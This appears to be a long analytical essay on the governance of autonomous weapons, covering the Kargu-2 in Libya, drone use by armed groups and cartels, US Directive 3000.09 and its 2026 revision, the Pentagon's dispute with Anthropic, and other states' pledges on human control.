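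STM could have given the assurance that covered the most users. If its software prevented attacks without an operator's approval, that limit would have applied to every Kargu-2 until somebody changed the software, whether the operator was a Turkish soldier, a Libyan militiaman or one of Haftar's men who had captured the drone. But others could have relied on that assurance only if outside experts had examined the code and confirmed that the drones in Libya were running that version.

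The GNA could legally order its forces to approve every target, but its ability to enforce such an order was doubtful. The panel described armed groups that had infiltrated state institutions, and at least 4,000 Syrian fighters under the command of the GNA's forces. Libya's attorney general wanted one of the GNA's commanders on suspicion of belonging to Islamic State. A promise by the GNA would have formally covered all these units, but in practice it would have restrained only those that chose to obey.

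A militia that had the drone could have kept a promise about its use better than anyone else, but the promise would have covered only the militia's own members and lasted only while it stayed on the same side. The Kaniyat, a militia from the town of Tarhunah, was the GNA's 7th Brigade until it became Haftar's 9th Brigade in early 2019. If it had owned Kargu-2s by then, it would presumably have taken them to Haftar's side, along with anyone Turkey had trained to fly them.

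Nasu argues that autonomous weapons leave no gap in legal accountability, because commanders always answer for the weapons they use. This is persuasive as a statement of law, but in Libya a prosecutor would first have had to identify the commander, and might have had to choose between a Turkish adviser, a GNA officer and a militia leader.

None of these promises would have restrained Haftar's suppliers. The panel found that the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Russia had all broken the embargo on his behalf, and counted at least 505 Russian military cargo flights to Libya in 2020. It also listed a Harpy, the autonomous radar-hunting munition, among the weapons supplied to the GNA, but did not name a state responsible, so there is no identified exporter to ask for an assurance.

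The embargo already bound everyone, but the panel called it "totally ineffective", partly because the states breaking it controlled the whole supply chain. When European naval forces tried to inspect one cargo ship in June 2020, the crews of three Turkish frigates said it was under their protection. In May 2026, Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) reported that the panel had again found continuous breaches, with Turkey among the five states named.

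Proxy wars may become harder to restrain as weapons become more autonomous. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that autonomous systems and faster decisions weaken the ways patrons used to restrain the forces they sponsored. In Libya, Turkey could have stopped deliveries to the GNA over a period of weeks, but not a drone that a Libyan crew had already launched.

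### Armed groups and criminal organisations

The Libyan militias were at least nominally fighting for a government. Groups with no such tie have also used drones, including Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Houthi movement in Yemen and Islamic State. Most either adapted commercial models or received drones from a state. When a state supplies the drones, it can be hard to tell who carried out an attack. For instance, the Houthis claimed a strike on Saudi oil installations in September 2019, but Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran.

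Criminal organisations have also begun using drones as weapons. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. There were another 260 in the first half of 2023, a pace of more than 500 a year. Better counting may explain some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain a hundredfold rise in three years. People linked to the cartels have also reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, though the number of attacks was growing well before those reports.

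Kempkey and colleagues conclude that such groups have so far acquired human skill, not knowledge of AI. As of late 2026 there appears to be no confirmed case of an armed group or criminal organisation using a drone that selected its own target. The Kargu-2 is the nearest candidate, but it is not established that a militia launched one or that the autonomous mode was on. The absence of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring, because investigators would usually need to recover a drone and read its software to know whether it had selected its own target. Ukraine could do that in Zaporizhzhia, but a Mexican village has no comparable forensic team.

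If landmines count as autonomous weapons, armed groups have used such weapons for decades. A drone that searches for people would still be a new danger, because it can come to civilians, whereas they can learn to avoid a minefield.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned in November that autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations, according to Anews' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026). His office was especially concerned about weapons that target people. In remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*, Türk said the right to life obliges states to limit the spread of potentially lethal weapons for unauthorised use. He considers a ban on autonomous weapons that target people the most effective way to do so.

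### Outside the rules between states

States that take the law of war seriously review new weapons before using them, and some require tests of how a weapon behaves when it loses its communications link or an enemy interferes with it. These procedures depend on lawyers, test ranges and officers with the authority to reject a weapon. A cartel has none of these, and even if it did, nobody could inspect it. Armed groups also can't join the treaties that states make with one another.

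Armed groups outside regular armies are still subject to the law. The basic rules of humanitarian law bind both sides in a civil war, and the UN panel found that both sides in Libya had broken them. Ordinary criminal law applies to cartels. But a court can act only after an attack, and only if the police can catch those responsible, whereas a weapons review is meant to prevent the attack.

Since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has persuaded dozens of armed groups to sign pledges against anti-personnel mines. A group has some reason to keep such a pledge if it governs territory and wants recognition, or if it depends on the local population for food and recruits. It could make a similar pledge about autonomous drones, but outsiders would find it harder to verify because a banned targeting mode may be a few lines of software rather than a visible object like a mine.

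Türk's proposed ban would affect armed groups mainly through the states that supply them. If no state made drones designed to hunt people, groups could not buy, capture or receive them. This argument is strong when applied to purpose-built weapons like the Kargu-2, but weaker for software that runs on consumer parts, which a group could obtain without any state's help. A ban would also need the support of the states that arm proxies, and several of them have been breaking the embargo on Libya for years.

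### What still holds armed groups back

Flying an attack drone well takes practice, and so does learning to get past an opponent's defences. Kempkey and colleagues regard conflict zones as dangerous partly because people learn things there that they could not learn from published instructions. Better software might reduce the need for practice, since a drone that finds its own target needs a less skilful pilot. An armed group would still need someone to make the software reliable, and would depend on that person not being killed or imprisoned.

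Restricting supply is another way to limit these weapons, although export controls are poorly suited to small drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among 35 states, mainly covers drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, and its strictest rules are for those that can carry half a tonne that far. STM gives the Kargu's range as 10 kilometres and its weight as 7.7 kilograms. National controls can cover smaller items, and they allow a state to withhold parts that a foreign army needs, even though it has no authority over that army. EurAsian Times reports that in April 2021 Canada suspended sales of advanced drone technology to Turkey, which it accused of using Canadian equipment to help Azerbaijan in its war with Armenia.

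That works when few companies make the part and they know their customers, but much less well for ordinary electronics, such as the consumer computer that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. A seller can refuse an order from a known front company but cannot easily trace a board that has passed through several resellers. Controls on such goods probably raise a group's costs and slow it down without stopping it.

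Armed groups also want reliable weapons. A cartel trying to kill a particular rival gains little from a drone that attacks the first person it detects, and its members may have to live among the victim's relatives. UNIDIR, however, expects the first users of autonomous weapons to be those willing to accept unreliable ones, with little concern for bystanders. Both views are plausible because groups have different aims, and one that wants to terrorise a town may not care much whom its drones hit.

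Jamming could give even a careful group reason to switch from pilots to self-targeting software. Suppose its pilots hit the target on half of their flights without jamming and on a tenth with it, while the software succeeds on a quarter of flights either way. The group does better with pilots unless its opponents jam more than five flights in eight. A cartel whose rivals have no jammers has little reason to switch, but an insurgency fighting a well-equipped army might. Police who buy jammers to stop piloted drones will protect people at first, but they will also give the groups they are fighting a reason to stop using pilots.

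## The United States directive on autonomous weapons

Since 2012, the United States has had a procedure for reviewing autonomous weapons before they are used, which armed groups lack. It is set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. According to Human Rights Watch, one of the directive's main critics, no country had published such a detailed policy before. The Pentagon revised it in 2023, and it is still the best-documented assurance that any state has given about these weapons. But it permits more than officials often suggest, and outsiders can check compliance with very few of its requirements.

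### No rule that a human must be in the loop

The central rule in both versions is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither defines "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch complains that it is also unclear who decides what is appropriate.

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive requires senior officials to verify, before a weapon enters formal development, that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force both when they plan the weapon's use and when they employ it. Because planning comes before anyone activates the weapon, a commander could apparently satisfy the rule by deciding where it searches, for how long and for what, and then leaving the choice of individual targets to its software. That might be appropriate for a weapon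 that hunts submarines in an empty sea but not for a drone over a city. A flexible standard makes sense for such different weapons, but it makes it very hard for an outsider to show that any particular weapon breaks the rule.

Some American officers have believed the rule was stricter than it is. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Gregory Allen cites two examples from 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point. General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said much the same about lethal attacks on people. Allen writes that no such requirement exists and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The directive exempted some of the weapons Pelini was working on from senior review.

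These officers' mistake probably made the armed forces more cautious than the directive required. Allen considers this caution a problem because it discouraged people from developing weapons that the policy allowed. It is also a problem for anyone relying on American restraint, because caution based on custom can disappear without any announcement.

Officials still describe a stricter policy in public than the directive sets out. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official also said, according to NDTV, that the department's "AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". Patriot's automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it, so the second statement can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older software that follows written rules. The directive does not make that distinction, because it defines autonomy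 by what a weapon can do. The official may have described current practice accurately, but the Pentagon could change that practice without changing the directive.

### Tests, limits and consoles

The directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, which appears only when a weapon's parts interact with one another and their surroundings in ways nobody planned. If engineers later change the software, they must test again to check that the safety features still work.

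Under the 2023 version, these tests should provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended, but the directive doesn't define this with a number. Suppose the Pentagon wants to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon attacks the wrong thing in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. If encounters are independent, testers would need about 30,000 in a row without a mistake, because a weapon with exactly that error rate has a 5 per cent chance (0.9999^30,000) of passing. Three hundred flawless live trials would show only that the rate is probably below one in 100. With so many trials needed, most would have to be simulations, which may leave out the situation that causes a failure.

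The directive also sensibly requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behaviour. However, every substantial change to the software makes earlier trials weaker evidence of how the new version will behave.

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A drone without a receiver, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, can't get that input, so its designers would have to give it a safe way to end the engagement. This rule limits where and when a weapon attacks, but it does not require a person to see the target.

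The directive requires operators' consoles to show clearly what the system will do, what it leaves to the operator, and its current status, and to give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This rule is meant to prevent confusion like that of 2003, when the order to ready Patriot's launchers had the effect of permission to fire. But the USS Gettysburg's IFF was still displaying outdated signals in 2024, twelve years after the Pentagon first required reliable feedback on system status. Old equipment is expensive to fix, so the failure doesn't make the rule worthless, but the rule's existence is poor evidence that a particular console meets it.

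In the directive's 2023 glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Human Rights Watch objects that never attacking may be the right choice for a weapon without meaningful human control. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for developing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not specify any.

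### Senior review and its exceptions

Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. At each stage they must verify seven points, including human judgement, testing and a legal review. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets mean the earlier approval no longer covers it.

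The 2023 version exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed craft on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming.

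Except for the semi-autonomous weapons, these weapons may target only equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, the analyst who had commented on the Kargu-2, told Breaking Defense that "defending" could cover a great deal, since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as self-defence. Breaking Defense adds that enemy tanks count as equipment but usually have people inside.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons may be even broader, because it depends on what the Pentagon intends. A drone whose detector could choose a target unaided still counts as semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only what an operator has selected. Outsiders could not tell it from a drone meant to choose its own targets, as with the two kinds of Molniya.

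The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review, but the 2023 version dropped that exception. Another part of the directive still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver does not cover that part or the testing rules, so the change is smaller than it appears. The waiver does remove the senior officials' check that the services have done this work. Waivers are most likely in a war, when commanders are in a hurry to get new weapons and that check would be most useful.

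Breaking Defense reports that even the most advanced autonomous weapons were still experimental in 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, said the directive does not cover this stage of research. He added that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

### What the Pentagon changed in 2023

Horowitz called the new version "not a major policy change" on the day of its release, Breaking Defense reported. That is broadly right, but several revisions affect how well the directive guards against failures like those in Iraq, Ukraine and elsewhere.

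| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that loses its link | Must not attack targets that no operator has selected, unless senior officials approve the design | No separate rule, but a drone meant to do this would count as autonomous |
| Defences exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and craft | Also those protecting uncrewed craft, and networked weapons located away from the base they defend |
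| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Aim of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Loss of control | Named several times as a danger | No longer named |

The 2012 version repeatedly named "loss of control of the system" as a danger alongside unintended engagements, and sometimes added "to unauthorized parties". In a joint review of the new version, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic criticised the removal of these references. They argue that "control" is the right word because it includes both the judgement to stop a weapon and the physical ability to do so. A Pentagon official told them the department had removed the word "for technical accuracy", because people kept asking how control differed from judgement.

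The official's explanation is plausible, since the United States has long objected to the word "control" in the Geneva talks. But people can have sound judgement without having control, as the Fire Scout's operators presumably did during the 20 minutes when they could not direct their helicopter.

The revision matters more when a weapon stops responding to commands than when an enemy takes it over, because the 2023 version still requires protection against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 version incorporates, requires the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But the new definition of minimising failure refers only to unintended engagements. If an armed American drone flew off like the Russian S-70 and hit nobody, it might not count as a failure that the Pentagon has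 to minimise.

The removal of the separate rule on broken communication links has a similar effect. A drone designed to choose new targets when its link fails, which Scharre would call fail-deadly, should still require a senior review. A designer could read this directly in the 2012 directive but must now infer it from the definitions.

Breaking Defense argues that, under the new exemption for networked defences, a weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody is on site. The directive gives some grounds to doubt this. A weapon counts as supervised only if its design lets operators intervene before it does unacceptable damage, even when something fails, and the directive's list of failures includes degraded communications. A launcher that kept firing after losing contact with its only supervisor would hardly qualify, although a project office might interpret the definition more broadly.

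Human Rights Watch also objects to the new definition of an unintended engagement. The definition used to cover force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that the operators did not mean to target, and it now covers force "against" them. The critics fear that this leaves out a strike that hits its intended target but damages civilian infrastructure nearby. The Pentagon official said the aim was to broaden the definition. The critics' reading of the new wording is better, but their fear is somewhat exaggerated, because the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage. The senior review also now requires a weapon's design and planned use to account for risks to things that are not targets.

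Critics are right that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure". But no test could ensure that a weapon will never fail, so the new wording more accurately describes what testing can achieve.

### Whom the directive binds

The directive applies only to the Department of Defense, not to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to American police and border agencies. It also excludes some military systems, including cyber weapons, unarmed craft and mines. It would not cover a new version of the CAPTOR mine, even though that mine selected its own targets.

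The directive's definition of an unintended engagement is limited to "U.S. military operations". If a foreign air force hits the wrong target with an American weapon, as Kuwait's apparently did with an F/A-18 in March 2026, that is not an unintended engagement under the directive. Proposed foreign sales go through the existing export procedures, and the directive does not require buyers to adopt its rules on human judgement. The United States could make that a condition of a sale, much as Turkey could have done with the Kargu-2. It could usually do so openly, unlike Turkey in Libya.

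### The 2026 rewrite

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees AI starting actions under human monitoring. According to NDTV, it also states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon approved the revision without announcing it and has not published it.

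This makes American restraint partly conditional on what rivals do, or on what American planners believe rivals are doing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, makes a similar case for adopting AI faster, accusing competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. If a rival's planners think the same about the United States, the American directive will do little to reassure them.

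The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It also requires military and intelligence agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The president thereby restored the idea of control three years after the Pentagon removed several references to it. The requirement also applies to the CIA, but the memorandum leaves the rules for autonomous weapons to the Pentagon.

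A week later Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a hasty revision would pose to American troops and their allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. A new version of the directive could also be stricter. In July CSIS proposed treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would help close a gap in the current rules, under which software that prioritises targets for operators can remain part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

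The deadline for the update was 3 September 2026, and three months later no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it. It published both earlier versions, so keeping this one secret would be a significant change. Until a new version takes effect, the 2023 directive presumably still applies.

Meanwhile, Hegseth has shortened other reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September order on weapons that shoot down drones. Under the order, lawyers should complete a review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and one service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The order does not change the rules for firing these weapons. But many autonomous defences against drones are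 exempt from the senior review, so these shortened reviews are among the main checks they still face. There is good reason to hurry, because troops without defences may die while they wait for approval.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer to drive adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Brandi Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners aim to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January and to have a first version of the command working by 1 October 2027.

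The president can create the command without a new law, although the Senate would have to confirm the commander, according to the National Law Review. The command's planned powers to manage its own budget and buy equipment would probably need legislation. Vincent reports that if Congress does not act, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has. The Army has ordered its own command for autonomous systems, but Military Times notes that it has not explained how the two commands would fit together.

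The current directive does not provide for a command that both buys and uses autonomous weapons. It makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing weapons, while the other combatant commands mainly have duties related to their use. A command that did both would need both sets of duties.

A Senate committee has proposed a similar command that would also have authority over operational testing, the National Law Review reports. This could help correct faults faster, because the people who use a weapon would also run its trials. But the command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, which gives it a reason to accept doubtful test results. Any fault in shared software would also do more harm because it would affect more systems.

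The Pentagon has a separate office for checking operational tests. The administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

### The dispute with Anthropic

A company can also try to limit how an armed force uses its software. Anthropic, an AI company whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, barred their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop either limit, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk to national security.

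Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Its limit was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows such weapons after a review. The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could cause a model to shut down during an operation.

The courts have so far been divided. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and struck down a parallel designation made under a different law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the March designation by two votes to one, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

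Both arguments concern loss of control. Anthropic worries that a weapon will do something its operators did not foresee, while the Pentagon worries that somebody outside the chain of command will be able to stop it. The Pentagon's concern is legitimate, because soldiers may depend on a system that a company could disable. But a contract that forbids a use does not necessarily enable the supplier to disable the system, and the appeals court referred to a shutdown as a possibility, not as something that had happened. Anthropic's concern is consistent with the directive's requirement for evidence from tests, but Anthropic's blanket limit would have ruled out even a weapon that had passed those tests.

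The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system without the government's approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes that it is still unsettled whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as a lawful use. For now the executive largely decides for itself. A supplier's refusal was one of the few limits on American autonomous weapons from outside the government, and the Pentagon has made such a refusal very costly.

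### What an outsider can check

The public can read the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive but not the reviews they require. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, and Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get through one. Officials have said less since the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who would not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

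Allen takes the absence of applicants as proof that the review was rigorous, but the armed services might equally have had no suitable weapon ready, or have called their weapons semi-autonomous. Breaking Defense adds that officials might have granted waivers. Annual counts of reviews, approvals and waivers would help to distinguish these explanations, and the Pentagon could probably publish them without revealing much about any weapon.

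Accidents provide some evidence. The Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg revealed faults in the ship's IFF and Link 16, and the Pentagon's advisers published their criticisms of Patriot. This openness makes American assurances more credible than those of a state that never publishes an investigation. But it comes after people have been hurt, and it often leaves out near misses. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Even a secret record might help engineers and members of Congress notice a pattern before an accident.

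The bill would also write the senior review into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon. The House committee's version has less detail and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would get through Congress.

Putting the review into law would matter because the current policy is easy to change. A deputy secretary of defense signed each version, and neither needed approval from Congress. The 2012 version lasted just over ten years, with only a minor reissue in 2017, which suggests the policy can be stable when successive administrations agree with it. The June memorandum requires the Pentagon to reconsider the policy every year. Frequent review is reasonable when technology changes this quickly, but it means a rival deciding now what weapons to build for the 2030s cannot count on the American rules staying the same.

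## What China, Russia and other armed forces promise

China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Britain have made statements about keeping their weapons under human control or judgement, but they mean different things by those words. Some of the promises are so narrow that weapons already in service comply with them. None includes a way for outsiders to check whether the state is keeping it.

### China's five criteria

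In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Chinese diplomats propose banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the "acceptable" ones. They list five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

1. **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill. This leaves out reconnaissance drones and jammers but includes almost every attack drone.
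2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task". A single approval partway through would apparently be enough to take a weapon out of this category. So might a person's choice of search area, if the task begins with planning rather than launch.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it. It is unclear whether this includes a weapon with an off switch that fails under jamming.
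4. **Indiscriminate killing.** The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. A drone that looks only for trucks does not do this, even if it often mistakes ambulances for trucks.
5. **Evolution.** The weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. Few if any current weapons do this, because their neural networks normally stay fixed in flight.

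The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. In 2022, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which follows the Geneva talks, described them as a package. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that requiring all five makes the ban remarkably narrow, and finds that China did not change this requirement through 2025. The table applies the criteria to some familiar weapons.

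| Weapon | Lethal | No human control during the task | Cannot be stopped | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| AI Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Quadcopters reportedly used near Bakhmut | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | Arguably | Probably not |

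China would give up almost nothing by accepting its own ban, which covers only weapons that meet all five of its criteria. Even a landmine falls outside it, because a landmine does not learn. No sensible general would want a weapon that met all five, since it would be unstoppable, unpredictable and as dangerous to its owners as to anyone else. Lundgren and Wood add that armed forces almost certainly could not test a weapon that learns in real time well enough to field it. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons.

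In interviews for *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Chinese delegates disagreed that China's definition of these weapons was narrow. They expected rapid progress to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in countries like the United States. China's model is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, a precedent for banning a weapon before armies depend on it. States agreed to the protocol before such lasers were in general use, but armies could plausibly have wanted them.

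Mako concludes that a weapon lacking any one of the five characteristics can be highly autonomous as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement. China's description of acceptable weapons is stricter, requiring that they always be under human control and that people be able to suspend them at any time. The Zaporizhzhia drone was not unacceptable, because it was searching for particular objects and probably could not learn in flight, but it was not acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it.

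If China applied the second standard to all its weapons, its assurance would be stronger than the American one. But "at any time" can hardly be meant literally. As Finland's delegate pointed out in Geneva on 1 September 2026, every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. Singapore's delegate noted that air defences may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Both remarks come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

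At the same meeting, China proposed a looser rule under which designers would include "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" in a weapon "as needed". Its delegate explained that some small weapons deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. This safeguard is useful, but it does not let a person stop the weapon. The delegate also objected to listing limits on an operation's scale, duration and area, and wanted to mention only limits on the types of target.

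Little is known about how well China's own weapons meet its standards. Hindustan Times reports that in January China's state broadcaster showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, which could plan their own flight paths under jamming. The swarm may comply with both of China's standards, because drones that plan their own routes do not necessarily choose their own targets. But if the soldier spent ten seconds approving each drone's target, 200 approvals would take about 33 minutes. In a fast attack, the soldier would have to approve targets in groups or let the software choose them.

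### Russia's control without an operator

Russia defines human control so broadly that even a weapon nobody can contact might qualify. In a June position paper, the Russian Federation (2026) lists possible methods of control, including making a weapon more reliable, limiting its targets, duration or area, testing it in real conditions, training its operators, and supervising its manufacture and disposal. The list also includes the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon, but the paper leaves the choice of methods to each state and does not require control to be direct.

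In 2025, a year before the June paper, Russia set a firmer requirement. It told the UN Secretary-General that the control system of an AI weapon should let an operator "or the upper-level control system" change what the weapon is doing or switch it off. The mention of an upper-level control system weakens the requirement, because that system could be another computer. The June paper does not repeat the requirement, but it refers to the 2025 submission as the statement of Russia's principles, so the requirement presumably still stands.

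The Zaporizhzhia drone had no receiver, so neither an operator nor a higher system could have switched it off. If Russia acknowledged the attack, it could argue that its planners had controlled the drone by limiting its targets and area, or that the drone was not an autonomous weapon at all. In 2024 Russia proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that excludes "ordnance" and covers only machines that operate "without any involvement of the operator". A drone that explodes on its target might count as ordnance, and its operators were involved at least in choosing the petrol station.

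Russia has also made its weapons harder for outsiders to assess. It considers terms such as reliability, explainability and traceability too subjective for the international discussion, although greater reliability is the first item on its own list of methods. It told the UN that in 2022 its armed forces adopted a concept for developing and using AI weapons, but did not say what the concept requires. It also stresses that states must review new weapons under the law of war but need not publish the results.

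Russia seems to be trying anything that defeats jamming, with or without an operator. According to McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms*, the V2U attack drones that Ukraine examined in summer 2025 still had modems, whereas those from late 2025 had no communications hardware. Ukrainian intelligence has also found an Nvidia computer in a version of the Shahed drone and in a cruise missile. But Russia was the first to use large numbers of fibre-optic drones, which normally leave a pilot in control until impact. Some of its Geran drones steer themselves only in the final phase, towards a target that a person has selected.

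### Ukraine's rule and its exceptions

Ukraine has the most specific rule of the five. Its defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The article also says Ukraine has no official policy on the use of autonomous weapons. Both reports can be true if the ministry's rule is an internal instruction, but then outsiders cannot see how far it applies or who can waive it.

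The rule has apparently had exceptions. The reported test near Bakhmut would have broken the rule if it was already in force. The former defence minister's description of a test in Crimea suggests that the ministry exempts trials or can authorise them. Exempting trials is risky in wartime, because a "trial" may be an attack on real people.

The rule is also becoming easier to break. The ministry reported a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes between January and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and said that a human decides whether to use the technology. The ministry also describes, in UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*, software that detects enemy equipment and people by itself and keeps a drone on its target after the link breaks. It wants all its front-line drones to have such technology. A drone that can find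 a soldier and steer towards him needs only one more software permission to attack without an operator.

In Geneva, however, Ukraine's delegate supported requiring people to determine before an attack, from its expected effects, that it will be lawful. He also opposed removing the explanation of what control means, because some states could exploit its absence. Ukraine may have had Russia in mind, but the requirement would apply to Ukraine's own drones too.

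### Israel and Britain

Israel promises human judgement but not continuous control. In *Human Element in the use of lethal force*, a statement for the Israeli foreign ministry, Segev (2019) said that people would apply judgement throughout a weapon's life, from research and testing to planning and deployment, and would restrict where or when it operated if the law required it. In 2024 Israel told the UN that no international law requires "human control" over weapons and that existing law is sufficient. In September 2026 its delegate added that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design and mission settings, without supervising it continuously.

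The Israeli-made Harpy can be used without breaking Israel's promise, even though nobody has to choose the particular radar it attacks. The promise therefore rules out very little, and Israel is unlikely to break it.

According to press reports, Israel's best-known military AI systems, Lavender and Gospel, generate and rank targets for people to approve. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify terrorists and calls Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources. If the reports are accurate, the main danger in these systems is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

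Britain's promise sounded stronger because it relied on a demanding definition. Lundgren and Wood recount that British doctrine in 2017 defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", then declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Seminar's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons* reports that, by British officials' own criteria, no existing weapon was autonomous. The promise was therefore true but ruled out very little. At the time, Royal Navy ships carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect, select and fire at incoming missiles by itself, which makes it autonomous under the American definition.

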